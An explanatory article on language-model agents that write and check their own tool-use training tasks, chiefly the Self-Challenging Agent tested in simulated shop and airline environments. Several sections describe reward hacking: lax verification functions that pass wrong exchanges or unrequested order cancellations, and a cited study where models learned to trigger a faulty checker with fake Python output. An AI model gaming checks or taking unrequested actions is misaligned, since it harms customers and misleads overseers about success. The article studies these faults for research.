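# Language-model agents that set their own tool-use tasks: how they work and whether they are riskier than self-set puzzles

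## Tool-using agents and why their training tasks are scarce

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, calling a software tool, reading the result, and using it to choose the next step. Developers train such agents largely by trial and error, usually on tasks that people wrote and that a program can check. Since 2025, several research groups have had the model write the tasks as well. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores a set of tools, writes a task and a program to check it, and then learns by attempting that task. The method raises questions about safety as well as performance because the tasks consist of actions.

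### A shop assistant and its environment

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as assistants in a simulated online shop, where they look up orders, exchange items and cancel purchases. The shop is a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The assistant has 15 tools, which are small programs it calls by name with details such as an order number. Seven of the tools can change the database. A written policy sets the shop's rules, such as allowing exchanges only after delivery, and a second language model plays the customer.

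The tools, the data and the simulated customer together form the *environment*. Its *state* is whatever the database contains at a given moment. The agent never sees the state directly and learns about it by calling a tool or asking the customer. A *tool call* is one action that returns some text and may also change the state, for example by cancelling an order rather than just looking it up. A *rollout* is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the last.

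In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the agent takes an action $a_t$ at step $t$, the environment moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$. The agent chooses its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. When it stops after $T$ steps, a *verification function* $R(s_T, a_T)$ checks the final state and the agent's final answer and returns a reward, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure.

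For example, in one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The rules allow only the return or the swap. The customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both figures. Returning the bottle would refund $54.04 and the swap would save $41.64, so in a correct rollout the assistant changes the database only to record the return, and mentions both amounts. The verification function compares the whole final database with the expected one and searches the assistant's messages for the two numbers. The assistant can make any number of lookups and the conversation can go off topic, but if the assistant also cancels an unrelated order, the databases won't match and it fails.

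Yao and colleagues point out that even this careful check can miss policy violations. An assistant that made the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the shop's policy and could still score 1.

### Learning from checkable rewards

A developer can train a model on a task using only a verification function, without a demonstrated solution. In reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, the developer samples several rollouts of each task, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the actions in the successful rollouts become more likely. In the simplest version, with a reward of 0 or 1, the training objective multiplies the log-probability of each action by the reward of its rollout, so failed rollouts drop out of the sum. As Zhou and colleagues note, this is equivalent to training the model to imitate its own successes.

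The method became well known for its results on puzzles. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with ready-made tests. A rule compared the model's final answer with the correct one, and a compiler ran its code. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge these answers because it had found such judges vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

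DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same task and weights each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If 4 rollouts in a group of 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this makes the model's answers more like the ones marked correct and less like the others.

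Papers on these agents often report two measures of success. *Pass@1* is the share of test tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, and *Pass@4* is the share that it solves in at least one of four. Zhou and colleagues run every test task four times and compute both from the same runs. An agent that solved each task exactly once in four tries would have a Pass@1 of 25% and a Pass@4 of 100%. A wide gap means that the agent can find solutions but not reliably, so it is a promising starting point for training but not ready to serve customers. To measure reliability, Yao and colleagues also count the tasks that an agent solves in *every* one of several attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight of eight attempts.

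### Why tasks run short

A mathematics puzzle needs a question and an answer. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that such tasks are relatively easy to produce because they don't need a complex environment.

A task for the shop assistant needs more. The goal has to be reachable, so a request to exchange a lamp is useless if the customer never bought one. The starting state needs customers, orders and payment methods that fit together. The check has to accept every correct outcome and reject the wrong ones. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons why designing a task is laborious: the designer has to know what is possible from the starting state, choose a change worth asking for, and work out how a program could check that the agent made it.

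The parts of a task can interfere with one another. When Yao and colleagues wrote their tasks, they found that if an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer could answer differently from one run to the next. The final database would then differ too, and an agent that had made no mistake would fail. So they wrote each instruction, ran a model on it, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity and ran it again. They then ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined every task with few or no successes.

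Difficulty matters as well, because GRPO learns by comparing the rollouts in a group. If they all succeed or all fail, the weights are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues give the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts on a task that the agent solves with probability $p$. At a success rate of 2% and a group size of 16, about 72% of groups provide no training signal. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain put the lowest useful success rate at around 2 or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A good task therefore stops being useful as the model improves. *AutoGym* (2026) criticises hand-made environments in general on these grounds, because their tasks are fixed once written, models learn to solve them, and nobody can adapt them to a particular model's weaknesses.

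The agent also needs a practice environment that developers can copy and reset, because trial and error takes many attempts from the same starting point. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this is easy with a software repository and hard with a live online shop, since Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers therefore build clones of common applications, which takes a lot of labour. Many buy the clones from specialist vendors, along with the rules for grading. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, the first version a vendor supplies may have bugs or a grading scheme that rewards the wrong behaviour.

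Tool-use tasks take people a long time to make. AppWorld is a simulated world of nine everyday applications, modelled on apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. According to *Position* (2026), it has 457 functions that an agent can call, about 100 fictitious users, and 750 tasks derived from 250 scenarios. Its makers reported five months of human effort on data generation, which Liu and colleagues cite as their example of how much work is involved. For a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software, *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports 4 hours of annotation and 1.7 hours of first review per task. The highest of these figures per task is for programming. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites more than 40 hours of effort per task for FrontierCode, a benchmark whose tasks people wrote by hand.

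These figures are all for benchmarks, which have to meet a higher standard than training data, so they probably overstate what a training task costs. Market prices are a better guide. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. The environment is a separate expense, at about $20,000 for a replica of a website and perhaps $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Their interviewees had trouble managing experts and keeping up the quality as the number of tasks grew, but did not think experts were especially hard to find.

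Automation has since eased part of the shortage. *EnvSched* (2026) lists several systems that generate environments by program, including one with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios and another with 1,000 environments. The pipeline in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* turns recorded coding sessions into tasks in under two worker-hours per task, counting the time spent on rejected candidates. Quantity is now less of an obstacle, but tasks with trustworthy checks are still scarce, since a program that generates thousands of tasks also generates their checks, which no person has read.

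### Where self-set tasks came from

The direct ancestor of language-model agents that set their own tasks is *asymmetric self-play*. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) tested it in mazes, simulated control problems and the computer game StarCraft. A single agent has two separate policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. If the environment can be reset, it returns to its starting state and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. If actions can be reversed, Bob must instead undo what Alice did.

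The rewards keep the tasks at a useful level of difficulty. Bob receives $-\gamma t_B$ and Alice receives $\gamma \max(0, t_B - t_A)$, where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the times that Alice and Bob take and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice receives $7\gamma$ and Bob receives $-12\gamma$. Alice's reward rises with Bob's time and falls with its own, so its best strategy is to find the *simplest* task that Bob cannot yet do. The tasks therefore get harder as Bob improves, without a person having to design the sequence.

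Four years later, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the scheme to a simulated robot arm. Alice uses the arm to move objects on a table, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds, plus 1 point for any valid goal, and loses 3 points for leaving objects outside a set area. Every goal is achievable because Alice has just achieved it, and when Bob fails, it can learn by copying Alice's movements. Bob was later able to handle tasks that had never come up in training, such as stacking blocks and setting a table.

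Zhou and colleagues name asymmetric self-play as the forerunner of the Self-Challenging Agent, and Sukhbaatar was one of the two advisers on that project. Alice's goal was a physical arrangement, so Bob's work could be checked by comparing his arrangement with hers. A shop assistant has to work from an instruction in words, so somebody must decide which final states of the database count as having followed it. In the Self-Challenging Agent, the model decides this by writing each task in a format called Code-as-Task, which packages the instruction with its verification function and some test cases. Absolute Zero, a system from the same months of 2025, applied self-play to coding puzzles, where running the code determines the answer.

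A badly posed puzzle can teach a model to give wrong answers, whereas a badly posed task in the simulated shop can reward it for changing orders and payments in ways that no customer asked for. No real money moves during training, but the model may keep these habits afterwards. Does it matter for safety that the self-set task is an action in an environment and not a puzzle?

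## How a self-challenging agent writes, checks and learns from a task

Whether self-set tool-use tasks are riskier than self-set puzzles depends partly on which actions the training rewards. In the Self-Challenging Agent, the model determines this when it writes a task. Zhou and colleagues, who presented the method at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, use one language model in two roles. The *proposer* (which they call the challenger) explores an environment and writes tasks, and the *solver* (which they call the executor) attempts them. The model is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is small, with about 8 billion parameters. After the proposer writes a stock of tasks, a program discards the faulty ones, the solver attempts the rest, and the developers fine-tune the model on the results.

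### Exploring and writing

The proposer receives a prompt that describes the tools, includes a finished task as an example and, in the simulated shop, gives one customer's ID. It then uses the tools to explore the environment. In one run that Zhou and colleagues present, the proposer looked up the customer's details, which listed the payment methods and a single order. It then looked up the order and one of the products, and wrote a task about exchanging an item.

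The proposer needs the lookups because the tool documentation describes the tools but not the database's contents. Without lookups, it would have to invent order numbers, which the prompt forbids.

The result is a *Code-as-Task*, which has four parts. The instruction is a few sentences of plain English given to a simulated customer, who gradually passes the details on to the solver. The verification function is a short Python program that looks up the relevant records and returns true or false. The example solution is a series of tool calls that makes the requested change. The three failure cases are similar calls that should not pass, such as an exchange for the wrong item. During training, Llama-3.1-8B also simulates the customer, so one small model fills every role.

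### An exchange, worked through

The following example follows the pattern of the retail tasks in the paper's appendix, with shorter identifiers. Suppose the prompt gives the proposer the customer ID of Maria Lopez. The first lookup shows that Maria has a PayPal account and a credit card on file, and two orders. Order #W101 has arrived and contains a black desk lamp. Order #W102, for a kettle, is still pending. Another lookup shows that the shop also stocks the lamp in white and green. The proposer writes this instruction:

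> Your name is Maria Lopez and your email is maria@example.com. You want to exchange the black desk lamp in order #W101 for the white one and use PayPal for any price difference.

The researchers then remove the order number from the instruction, so that the solver has to identify the customer before it can find the order. The verification function reads:

```python
def evaluate():
    order = get_order_details("#W101")
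    return (order["status"] == "exchange requested"
            and order["exchange_items"] == ["lamp_black"]
            and order["exchange_new_items"] == ["lamp_white"]
            and order["exchange_payment_method_id"] == "paypal_1")
```

The function fetches the order and compares four of its fields with the values they should have after a correct exchange. The example solution is a single tool call:

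```python
exchange_delivered_order_items(
    order_id="#W101",
    item_ids=["lamp_black"],
    new_item_ids=["lamp_white"],
    payment_method_id="paypal_1")
```

One failure case is the same call with `lamp_green` in place of `lamp_white`. The order's status still becomes "exchange requested", but the third comparison fails and the function returns false. Of the other two failure cases, one charges the credit card instead of PayPal, and the other returns the lamp for a refund instead of exchanging it.

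The table shows how this check treats several attempts, and how a lazier check that looked only at the order's status would treat them.

| Attempt | Place in the task | Full check | Status-only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange black lamp for white, with PayPal | Example solution | Pass | Pass |
| Exchange black lamp for green, with PayPal | Failure case | Fail | Pass |
| Exchange black lamp for white, with credit card | Failure case | Fail | Pass |
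| Return black lamp for a refund | Failure case | Fail | Fail |
| Exchange black lamp for white, with PayPal, and cancel the kettle | None | Pass | Pass |

One of the faulty tasks that Zhou and colleagues reproduce has a status-only check like this. The customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, but the verification function tests only whether the order's status is "pending (item modified)". A solver could swap in the wrong item and still earn the reward.

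Even the full check wrongly passes the last row, where the solver has cancelled an order that Maria wanted to keep, because the function never looks at order #W102. τ-bench's whole-database check would catch this, but a Code-as-Task check in this style covers only the fields that the proposer named. The proposer could add a failure case that combines the right exchange with an unwanted cancellation, which would force it to write a broader check. But the sample failure cases in the retail and airline prompts show only wrong items, wrong payment methods and a cancellation in place of a change of flight, not a correct solution with an extra action added.

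### The automatic filter

A small model makes many mistakes when it writes tasks, so a program tests each one before the solver sees it. The program resets the database, which removes anything the proposer changed while exploring, and applies three conditions. All the code must run, the verification function must accept the example solution, and it must reject every failure case. If a condition fails, the program sends the error message back to the proposer, which can revise the task. (The prompt warns the proposer that it cannot redo an answer, presumably so that it tests its code first.)

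The filter is meant to prevent two kinds of error in the reward. A *false positive* is a rollout that earns the reward although the agent did not carry out the instruction. A *false negative* is a rollout that earns nothing because the task or its check is faulty. The cancelled kettle is a *side effect*, a change that was not part of the instruction. It is neither kind of error under these definitions, because the agent did make the exchange Maria wanted.

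The example solution guards against false negatives. If the proposer invents an order number, the solution fails the check, and the filter discards a task that no solver could have completed. The failure cases guard against false positives, because a check that accepts the wrong lamp will probably accept other mistakes too.

Most of the tasks the agent writes fail the checks. When Zhou and colleagues required only that the verification function run, 47.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's retail tasks passed. That fell to 9.5% when the example solution also had to pass, and to 5.2% when the function also had to reject the failure cases. Because so many tasks are discarded, generating them was the slowest step. On a machine with eight A100 processors, it took 32 hours for the retail tasks, compared with 24 for the rollouts and 3 for the fine-tuning.

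Testing the example solution without the failure cases made false positives more common. A check that accepts almost anything will accept even a wrong example solution, so lax checks pass this filter more often than careful ones. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 candidate tasks have a check that accepts anything, and that 60 of the other 960 have a correct solution. The filter keeps 100 tasks, and the share with a worthless check rises from 4% to 40%. Adding the failure cases removes these tasks, because a check that accepts anything also accepts the failure cases, which it should reject.

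Failure cases give more protection the closer they come to succeeding. In the lamp example, returning the lamp fails even the status-only check. If all three failure cases were this crude, the filter would keep a task with that check. Revision doesn't guarantee a better check either. A proposer that gets an error message can tighten the check or replace the failure case with one that is easier to reject, and the filter accepts both repairs.

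A more serious limit is that the filter runs the code without checking whether it matches the instruction. Suppose Maria's instruction mistakenly asked for the green lamp, but the code above stayed the same. The solution would pass, the failure cases would fail, and the filter would keep the task. A solver would then get no reward for sending the green lamp as instructed, but would get the reward if it sent the white one by mistake. Because the same model writes all four parts, it can also repeat one misunderstanding in both the instruction and the code.

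Zhou and colleagues name incomplete instructions as the main fault left after filtering and leave the problem open. In the rollouts they labelled by hand, the full filter had eliminated false positives, but many false negatives remained. In another of the reproduced tasks, the customer wants to return a thermostat and gives its item number and a PayPal account, but the instruction contains no name, email address or order number, so the assistant cannot find the customer's account. The example solution works because it already contains the order number. It shows that the tools can produce the right final state, but not that a solver could get there from the conversation.

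The other two environments, Calculation and Web Browsing, come from the M³ToolEval benchmark and use a simpler format. The solver uses tools to find a number or a short piece of text, and the check compares its answer with the expected one. A Calculation task includes an example solution whose result must equal the expected answer. For Web Browsing, the prompt requires only an instruction and an expected output from the proposer. Only the shop and airline environments reward the agent for changing something. In Calculation and Web Browsing, the reward depends on the answer alone, so the tasks are close to puzzles even though they involve tools.

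### Learning from successful rollouts

The solver attempts each surviving task many times. Zhou and colleagues collected 12,000 rollouts on 800 tasks, an average of 15 per task, and scored each rollout with the task's verification function.

Training then uses REINFORCE, the most basic method of reinforcement learning for a model that chooses among actions. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\tau$ for a rollout. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters, is

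$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ given $h_t$, everything it has seen and done so far. The responses of the tools and the customer also affect how likely a rollout is, but they drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the parameters being trained. Summed over the self-written tasks $c$, the corresponding loss to minimise is

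$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}\Big[R_c(s_T,a_T)\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

In practice the developer replaces the expectation with an average over $n$ sampled rollouts. Because $R_c$ is either 0 or 1, each failed rollout contributes exactly zero and each successful one keeps its full weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i\,:\,R_{c,i}=1}\;\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta\big(a^{(i)}_t \mid h^{(i)}_t\big).$$

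Apart from the constant $1/n$, this is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a set of examples. Here the examples are the model's own successful rollouts. If the solver attempts the lamp exchange 15 times and passes 3 times, the 3 successful rollouts are added to the training set and the other 12 are discarded. This procedure is usually called rejection fine-tuning.

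This simple procedure can perform almost as well as more elaborate methods. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared a version of it with GRPO on mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned only from its correct answers averaged 52.3% on three tests, compared with 56.3% when trained with GRPO. A refined version of the procedure, which corrects for differences between the model that produced the answers and the model being trained, reached 56.1%.

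The formula also shows why the two kinds of error have different consequences. If a faulty check rewards a rollout in which the solver sent Maria the green lamp, training raises the probability of every action in that rollout, including the wrong exchange. The model learns from this false positive exactly as it would from a real success. A false negative has a reward of 0, so it drops out of the sum. The model learns nothing from it, and the compute spent on the rollout is wasted.

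Each rollout that passes its task's check becomes a training example, so a task whose check accepts anything supplies all 15 of its rollouts, while a sound but difficult task that the solver completes once supplies only one. Tasks with bad checks can therefore make up a much larger share of the training data than of the task list.

False negatives can still do some harm, however. For example, the instruction might be "return one of my latest orders" when the check expects one particular order. A solver that asks which order the customer means gets no useful reply, while one that picks at random will sometimes pick the expected order. Only the lucky guesses enter the training set, so the model may learn to guess when it should ask.

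The asymmetry is also weaker under other reward schemes. Xiong and colleagues describe training with rewards of +1 and −1 as fine-tuning on the successes and unlearning the failures. Under that scheme, a correct rollout wrongly scored −1 teaches the model to avoid correct behaviour. GRPO has a similar effect in any group that contains both successes and failures.

Even so, experiments with methods of this kind have found that false positives do more damage than false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and eventually became about as accurate as with a sound checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the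 models learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and their accuracy levelled off below normal. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and likewise concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false positives that a model can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it.

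Those collapses took many rounds of training, in which a model that had found a loophole by chance used it more often in the next round and earned more reward for it. The main version of the Self-Challenging Agent has only one round. All its rollouts come from the original model, so it can learn to copy the false positives in that batch but cannot find new ones during training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a related effect of dropping failed rollouts: the model stays close to the behaviour that produced the data, which limits its progress until the developer collects new rollouts. Zhou and colleagues also tried methods without the one-round limit, including GRPO, which sample new rollouts throughout training, but only on the Calculation tasks, where the agent's reward depended on its answer.

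### Learning from a larger model

The same tasks can also serve for *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. Llama-3.1-8B still writes the tasks, but Llama-3.1-70B, a model with about nine times as many parameters, attempts them. The developers then train the small model to imitate the large one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau\in D}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

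where $D$ contains all the large model's rollouts. There is no reward in this formula. The verification function helps to filter the tasks, but it has no say in which rollouts the small model copies.

Zhou and colleagues kept the failed rollouts because they found that a much stronger model's failures can still be useful, for instance when the model notices a mistake and reasons about it. The small model therefore also learns from rollouts in which the large one took a wrong action and never corrected it. False positives and false negatives don't matter here because every rollout counts the same, whatever its score. The result depends on how well the large model behaves and on whether the instructions lead it to use the tools in varied ways.

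### What stays fixed

Training never changes the proposer (the "challenger"), which in both settings is the original Llama-3.1-8B working from a prompt. It receives no reward for the tasks it writes, so unlike Alice in asymmetric self-play, it has no incentive to set tasks at the edge of the solver's ability. It doesn't learn to write harder tasks or to write checks that the solver can exploit, so any exploitable check is a mistake rather than a strategy reinforced by training.

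The filter affects which tasks the solver sees. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the example solution and found that the retail tasks that passed the filter varied less in difficulty than the full set Llama-3.1-8B had written. When Llama-3.1-70B was the proposer, the filter hardly changed the spread of difficulty. But the filter only selects from what a fixed proposer has written, and the improved solver does not write a harder set. Later systems also train the proposer, and one of them, Liu and colleagues' Explorer-Zero, outperforms the Self-Challenging Agent in all three environments where they compared the two.

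People still build the tools, fill the database and set the state in which each task begins. They also write the prompts and sample tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes responded badly to small changes in these long prompts. In the shop, people also choose the customer. The proposer sets what that customer wants and what counts as success, but its tasks are limited to changes that the shop's existing tools can make to its existing records.

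## What the 2025 experiments showed

Training Llama-3.1-8B on tasks it had written itself raised its average single-attempt success rate from 12.0% to 23.5%. But the average covers four very different environments, and most of the gain came from one where the agent looks up facts without changing anything.

### The four environments

Two of the environments come from M³ToolEval, a set of 82 tasks that Wang, Chen and colleagues put together for *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). In Calculation, the agent has about six tools in each of four areas: planning trips, checking DNA sequences, decoding messages and working out trades. In one test task, the agent has to recover a message from a string of hexadecimal code. The message's letters were shifted by three places and then reversed before it was encoded. The tool documentation contains almost everything the agent needs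 to know. In Web Browsing, the agent starts on the landing page of an artificial website and follows links to find a fact, such as which department an employee works in.

Retail, the simulated shop, and Airline both come from τ-bench. In Airline, the agent books, changes and cancels flights under rules about baggage, payment and membership that are more complicated than the shop's. Zhou and colleagues noticed that an agent could pass 40% of the 50 Airline tasks by taking no action, so they removed those tasks, leaving 30.

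The proposer wrote 800 training tasks and the solver attempted them 12,000 times. These figures apparently apply to each environment separately. The researchers then tested the trained model on the benchmarks' own tasks, allowing at most 15 steps per attempt. In Retail and Airline, Llama-3.1-8B simulated the customer during training, and GPT-4o did so during the tests.

### Most of the gain came from Web Browsing

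The table shows Pass@1 before and after self-improvement, in which the model learned only from its own successful rollouts. The published percentages are consistent with 48 Calculation tasks and 34 Web Browsing tasks, which add up to the 82 tasks in M³ToolEval.

| Environment | Test tasks | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 48 | 20.3% | 31.8% | 11.5 | 25% |
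| Web Browsing | 34 | 16.2% | 44.9% | 28.7 | 62% |
| Retail | 115 | 8.9% | 13.0% | 4.1 | 9% |
| Airline | 30 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 1.7 | 4% |
| Average | | 12.0% | 23.5% | 11.5 | |

If Web Browsing were excluded, the average would have risen from 10.6% to 16.3%, an increase of about half. In Web Browsing, the model succeeded more often in one attempt after training than it had in four attempts before training, when its Pass@4 was 42.1%.

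This may be because the proposer explored the site before writing its questions, so they had real answers. Code-as-Task probably had little to do with it, since the Web Browsing prompt didn't ask for example solutions or failure cases. The training and test tasks also seem to use the same set of pages, so the model may have learned where the site keeps its information as well as how to search for it.

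Calculation and Web Browsing, which both reward the agent for an answer, account for 87% of the gain. The other 13% comes from the two environments in which the agent changes records. The headline result is therefore mostly evidence about training an agent to answer questions with tools, and much weaker evidence about training it to act on other people's orders and bookings.

In Retail, the percentages correspond to 41 successes in 460 attempts before training and 60 afterwards. The number of tasks solved at least once in four attempts rose from 18 to 29, so the improvement is probably real, though small. Some of the successes may have required no action. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 6% of the Retail tasks, or about 7 of the 115, and the training experiment seems to have included those tasks.

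The Airline result could easily be chance, since the model succeeded in 3 of 120 attempts before training and 5 of 120 afterwards. It solved 3 of the 30 tasks at least once before training, and 3 again afterwards.

These scores can't show whether training made harmful actions more or less common. τ-bench compares the whole database with the expected result, so a successful attempt can't include an unwanted cancellation. But an assistant that gives up and one that cancels the wrong order both score 0, and 87% of the Retail attempts still failed after training.

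The scores are also specific to this experiment, in which GPT-4o solved only 18.7% of the Retail tasks. It solved about 61% when Yao and colleagues tested it using its built-in tool calling. Zhou and colleagues instead had it write out its reasoning followed by Python code, which may explain much of the difference.

These 2025 results are all for a small model, and agents have since become much better at such tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that by May 2026 some models had nearly saturated τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. Small models have improved too. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) lists a Retail score of 45.2% for a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as the Llama model. Qwen3-8B is newer, so its higher score doesn't show that its training method was better.

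### An earlier method that writes tasks without exploring

Zhou and colleagues compared the Self-Challenging Agent with an earlier method that also has a model invent tasks for an agent to practise. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author, introduced that method for agents that browse the web by looking at screenshots. In PAE, the proposer writes only an instruction, and a prompted model judges whether the agent succeeded.

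PAE worked well in its original setting. The proposer often had only a website's name to work from, and the judge had the agent's answer and the last three screenshots. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model first trained on demonstrations by Claude 3 Sonnet, a stronger model. Further training on the invented tasks raised its success rate on 13 real websites from 14.9% to 22.3%. The judge disagreed with human reviewers in 8.6% of individual cases.

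Zhou, Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with checks that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote in code, and the results were worse. The checks often depended on things the model had made up, such as a web address that didn't exist, so most of the tasks were impossible. Checks in code are therefore not automatically better than a model's judgement. In Retail and Airline, the Self-Challenging Agent's lookups and example solutions guard against this problem.

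In the 2025 comparison, Llama-3.1-8B served as PAE's proposer, agent and judge. The next table gives Pass@1 for both methods, and its last two columns show results with distillation from Llama-3.1-70B.

| Environment | PAE, self-improvement | Self-Challenging, self-improvement | PAE, distillation | Self-Challenging, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 27.6% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
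| Web Browsing | 14.0% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 50.0% |
| Retail | 9.8% | 13.0% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Airline | 0.0% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 12.9% | 23.5% | 30.1% | 32.2% |

In self-improvement, PAE raised the average by less than one point. Its proposer had only the tool documentation or the first web page to work from. That was enough for Calculation, where PAE gained 7.3 points, but not for the other environments, because a model may have learned in earlier training what people do on Amazon, but it has no information about what a fictional customer has ordered. In one of PAE's Retail tasks, the customer wants to return "some items" from any delivered orders and exchange the rest for others of the same type, without saying which. No particular outcome would be correct, but the judge, which was the same small model, still had to return a verdict.

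PAE did much better in distillation, where its average came within 2.1 points of the Self-Challenging Agent's. Distillation uses no reward, so a bad judge does no harm, and the larger model can demonstrate useful behaviour even when the request is vague. Precise tasks still helped in Retail, where the Self-Challenging Agent led by 5.2 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that precise tasks prompt the larger model to explore more of the environment.

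The comparison can't show which part of the newer method matters most, because the two methods differ in how the proposer explores, how tasks are formatted and how success is judged. Web Browsing alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the Self-Challenging Agent's lead in self-improvement.

The distilled model averaged 32.2%, better than the self-improved model but below its teacher's 41.3%. Training it only on the teacher's successful rollouts lowered its average to 27.8%, which supports the decision to keep the failed ones. Nearly all of the drop was in Calculation and Web Browsing, while Retail hardly changed. Discarding failures also leaves fewer examples to learn from, which may explain part of the drop.

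### Changing the algorithm and the tasks

The main results come from rejection fine-tuning on a fixed batch of rollouts. In Calculation, Zhou and colleagues also tried three other algorithms on the self-written tasks. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also learns from a fixed batch, but uses pairs of better and worse rollouts. GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are *online* methods, which collect new rollouts from the model as it changes. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward and limits the size of each update. Each round of online training used 32 tasks, with 8 new rollouts per task.

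The fixed-batch methods raised Pass@1 from 20.3% to as much as 31.8%. Without using a larger model, online training raised it to 43.2%, which was about twice the gain and equal to the result of distillation from the 70-billion-parameter model in the same environment. The simplest training method therefore missed much of the improvement that the self-written tasks made possible.

Online training was less reliable. In a poorly tuned run, GRPO's success rate suddenly dropped to 0% near the end of training. A collapse like this can come from unstable updates or from a model learning to exploit a faulty check, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this one to the tuning. The Calculation runs don't show whether the same training would be stable in an environment where the agent changes records, or what habits it would reinforce there.

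A developer who wants more training data can generate more tasks or collect more rollouts of each one. To compare the two, the researchers trained on 200, 400 and 800 Calculation tasks and varied the number of rollouts per task. More rollouts always improved performance on the training tasks. On the test tasks, more rollouts slightly reduced performance with 200 training tasks, helped only a little with 400, and improved performance steadily only with 800.

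This pattern is typical of overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples instead of a skill it can use elsewhere. It supports the case for automatic task writing, because people who write tasks by hand find variety the hardest thing to supply. A rising success rate on tasks the model wrote itself is therefore weak evidence of progress, since the model can improve on those tasks while getting worse at tasks written by others.

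Tasks made under human supervision still worked better. To create them, the researchers wrote five sample tasks for each of the four Calculation areas and had Llama-3.1-8B produce similar ones, with detailed notes on how each tool worked. The model then attempted each task 16 times. The researchers kept a task only if its most common answer came up in 25% to 50% of attempts, and they used that answer as the reference solution. They also inspected the tasks by hand.

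Zhou and colleagues trained one model on 800 of these supervised tasks and another on 800 self-written tasks, using PPO with identical settings. The model trained on supervised tasks got better test results. They attribute the gap to faults that remain in the self-written tasks, such as missing information. But the samples had been written to resemble the test tasks, and the selection by agreement removed tasks that were very easy or very hard. Either could have improved the results even if every self-written check had been sound.

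### What the agent learned

Zhou and colleagues also examined whether practice in one environment helped in the others. Their main results come from four models, each trained on a different environment. A single model trained on the data from all four averaged 23.0%, compared with 23.5% for the separate models. It did slightly better in Web Browsing, slightly worse in Calculation and Retail, and the same in Airline.

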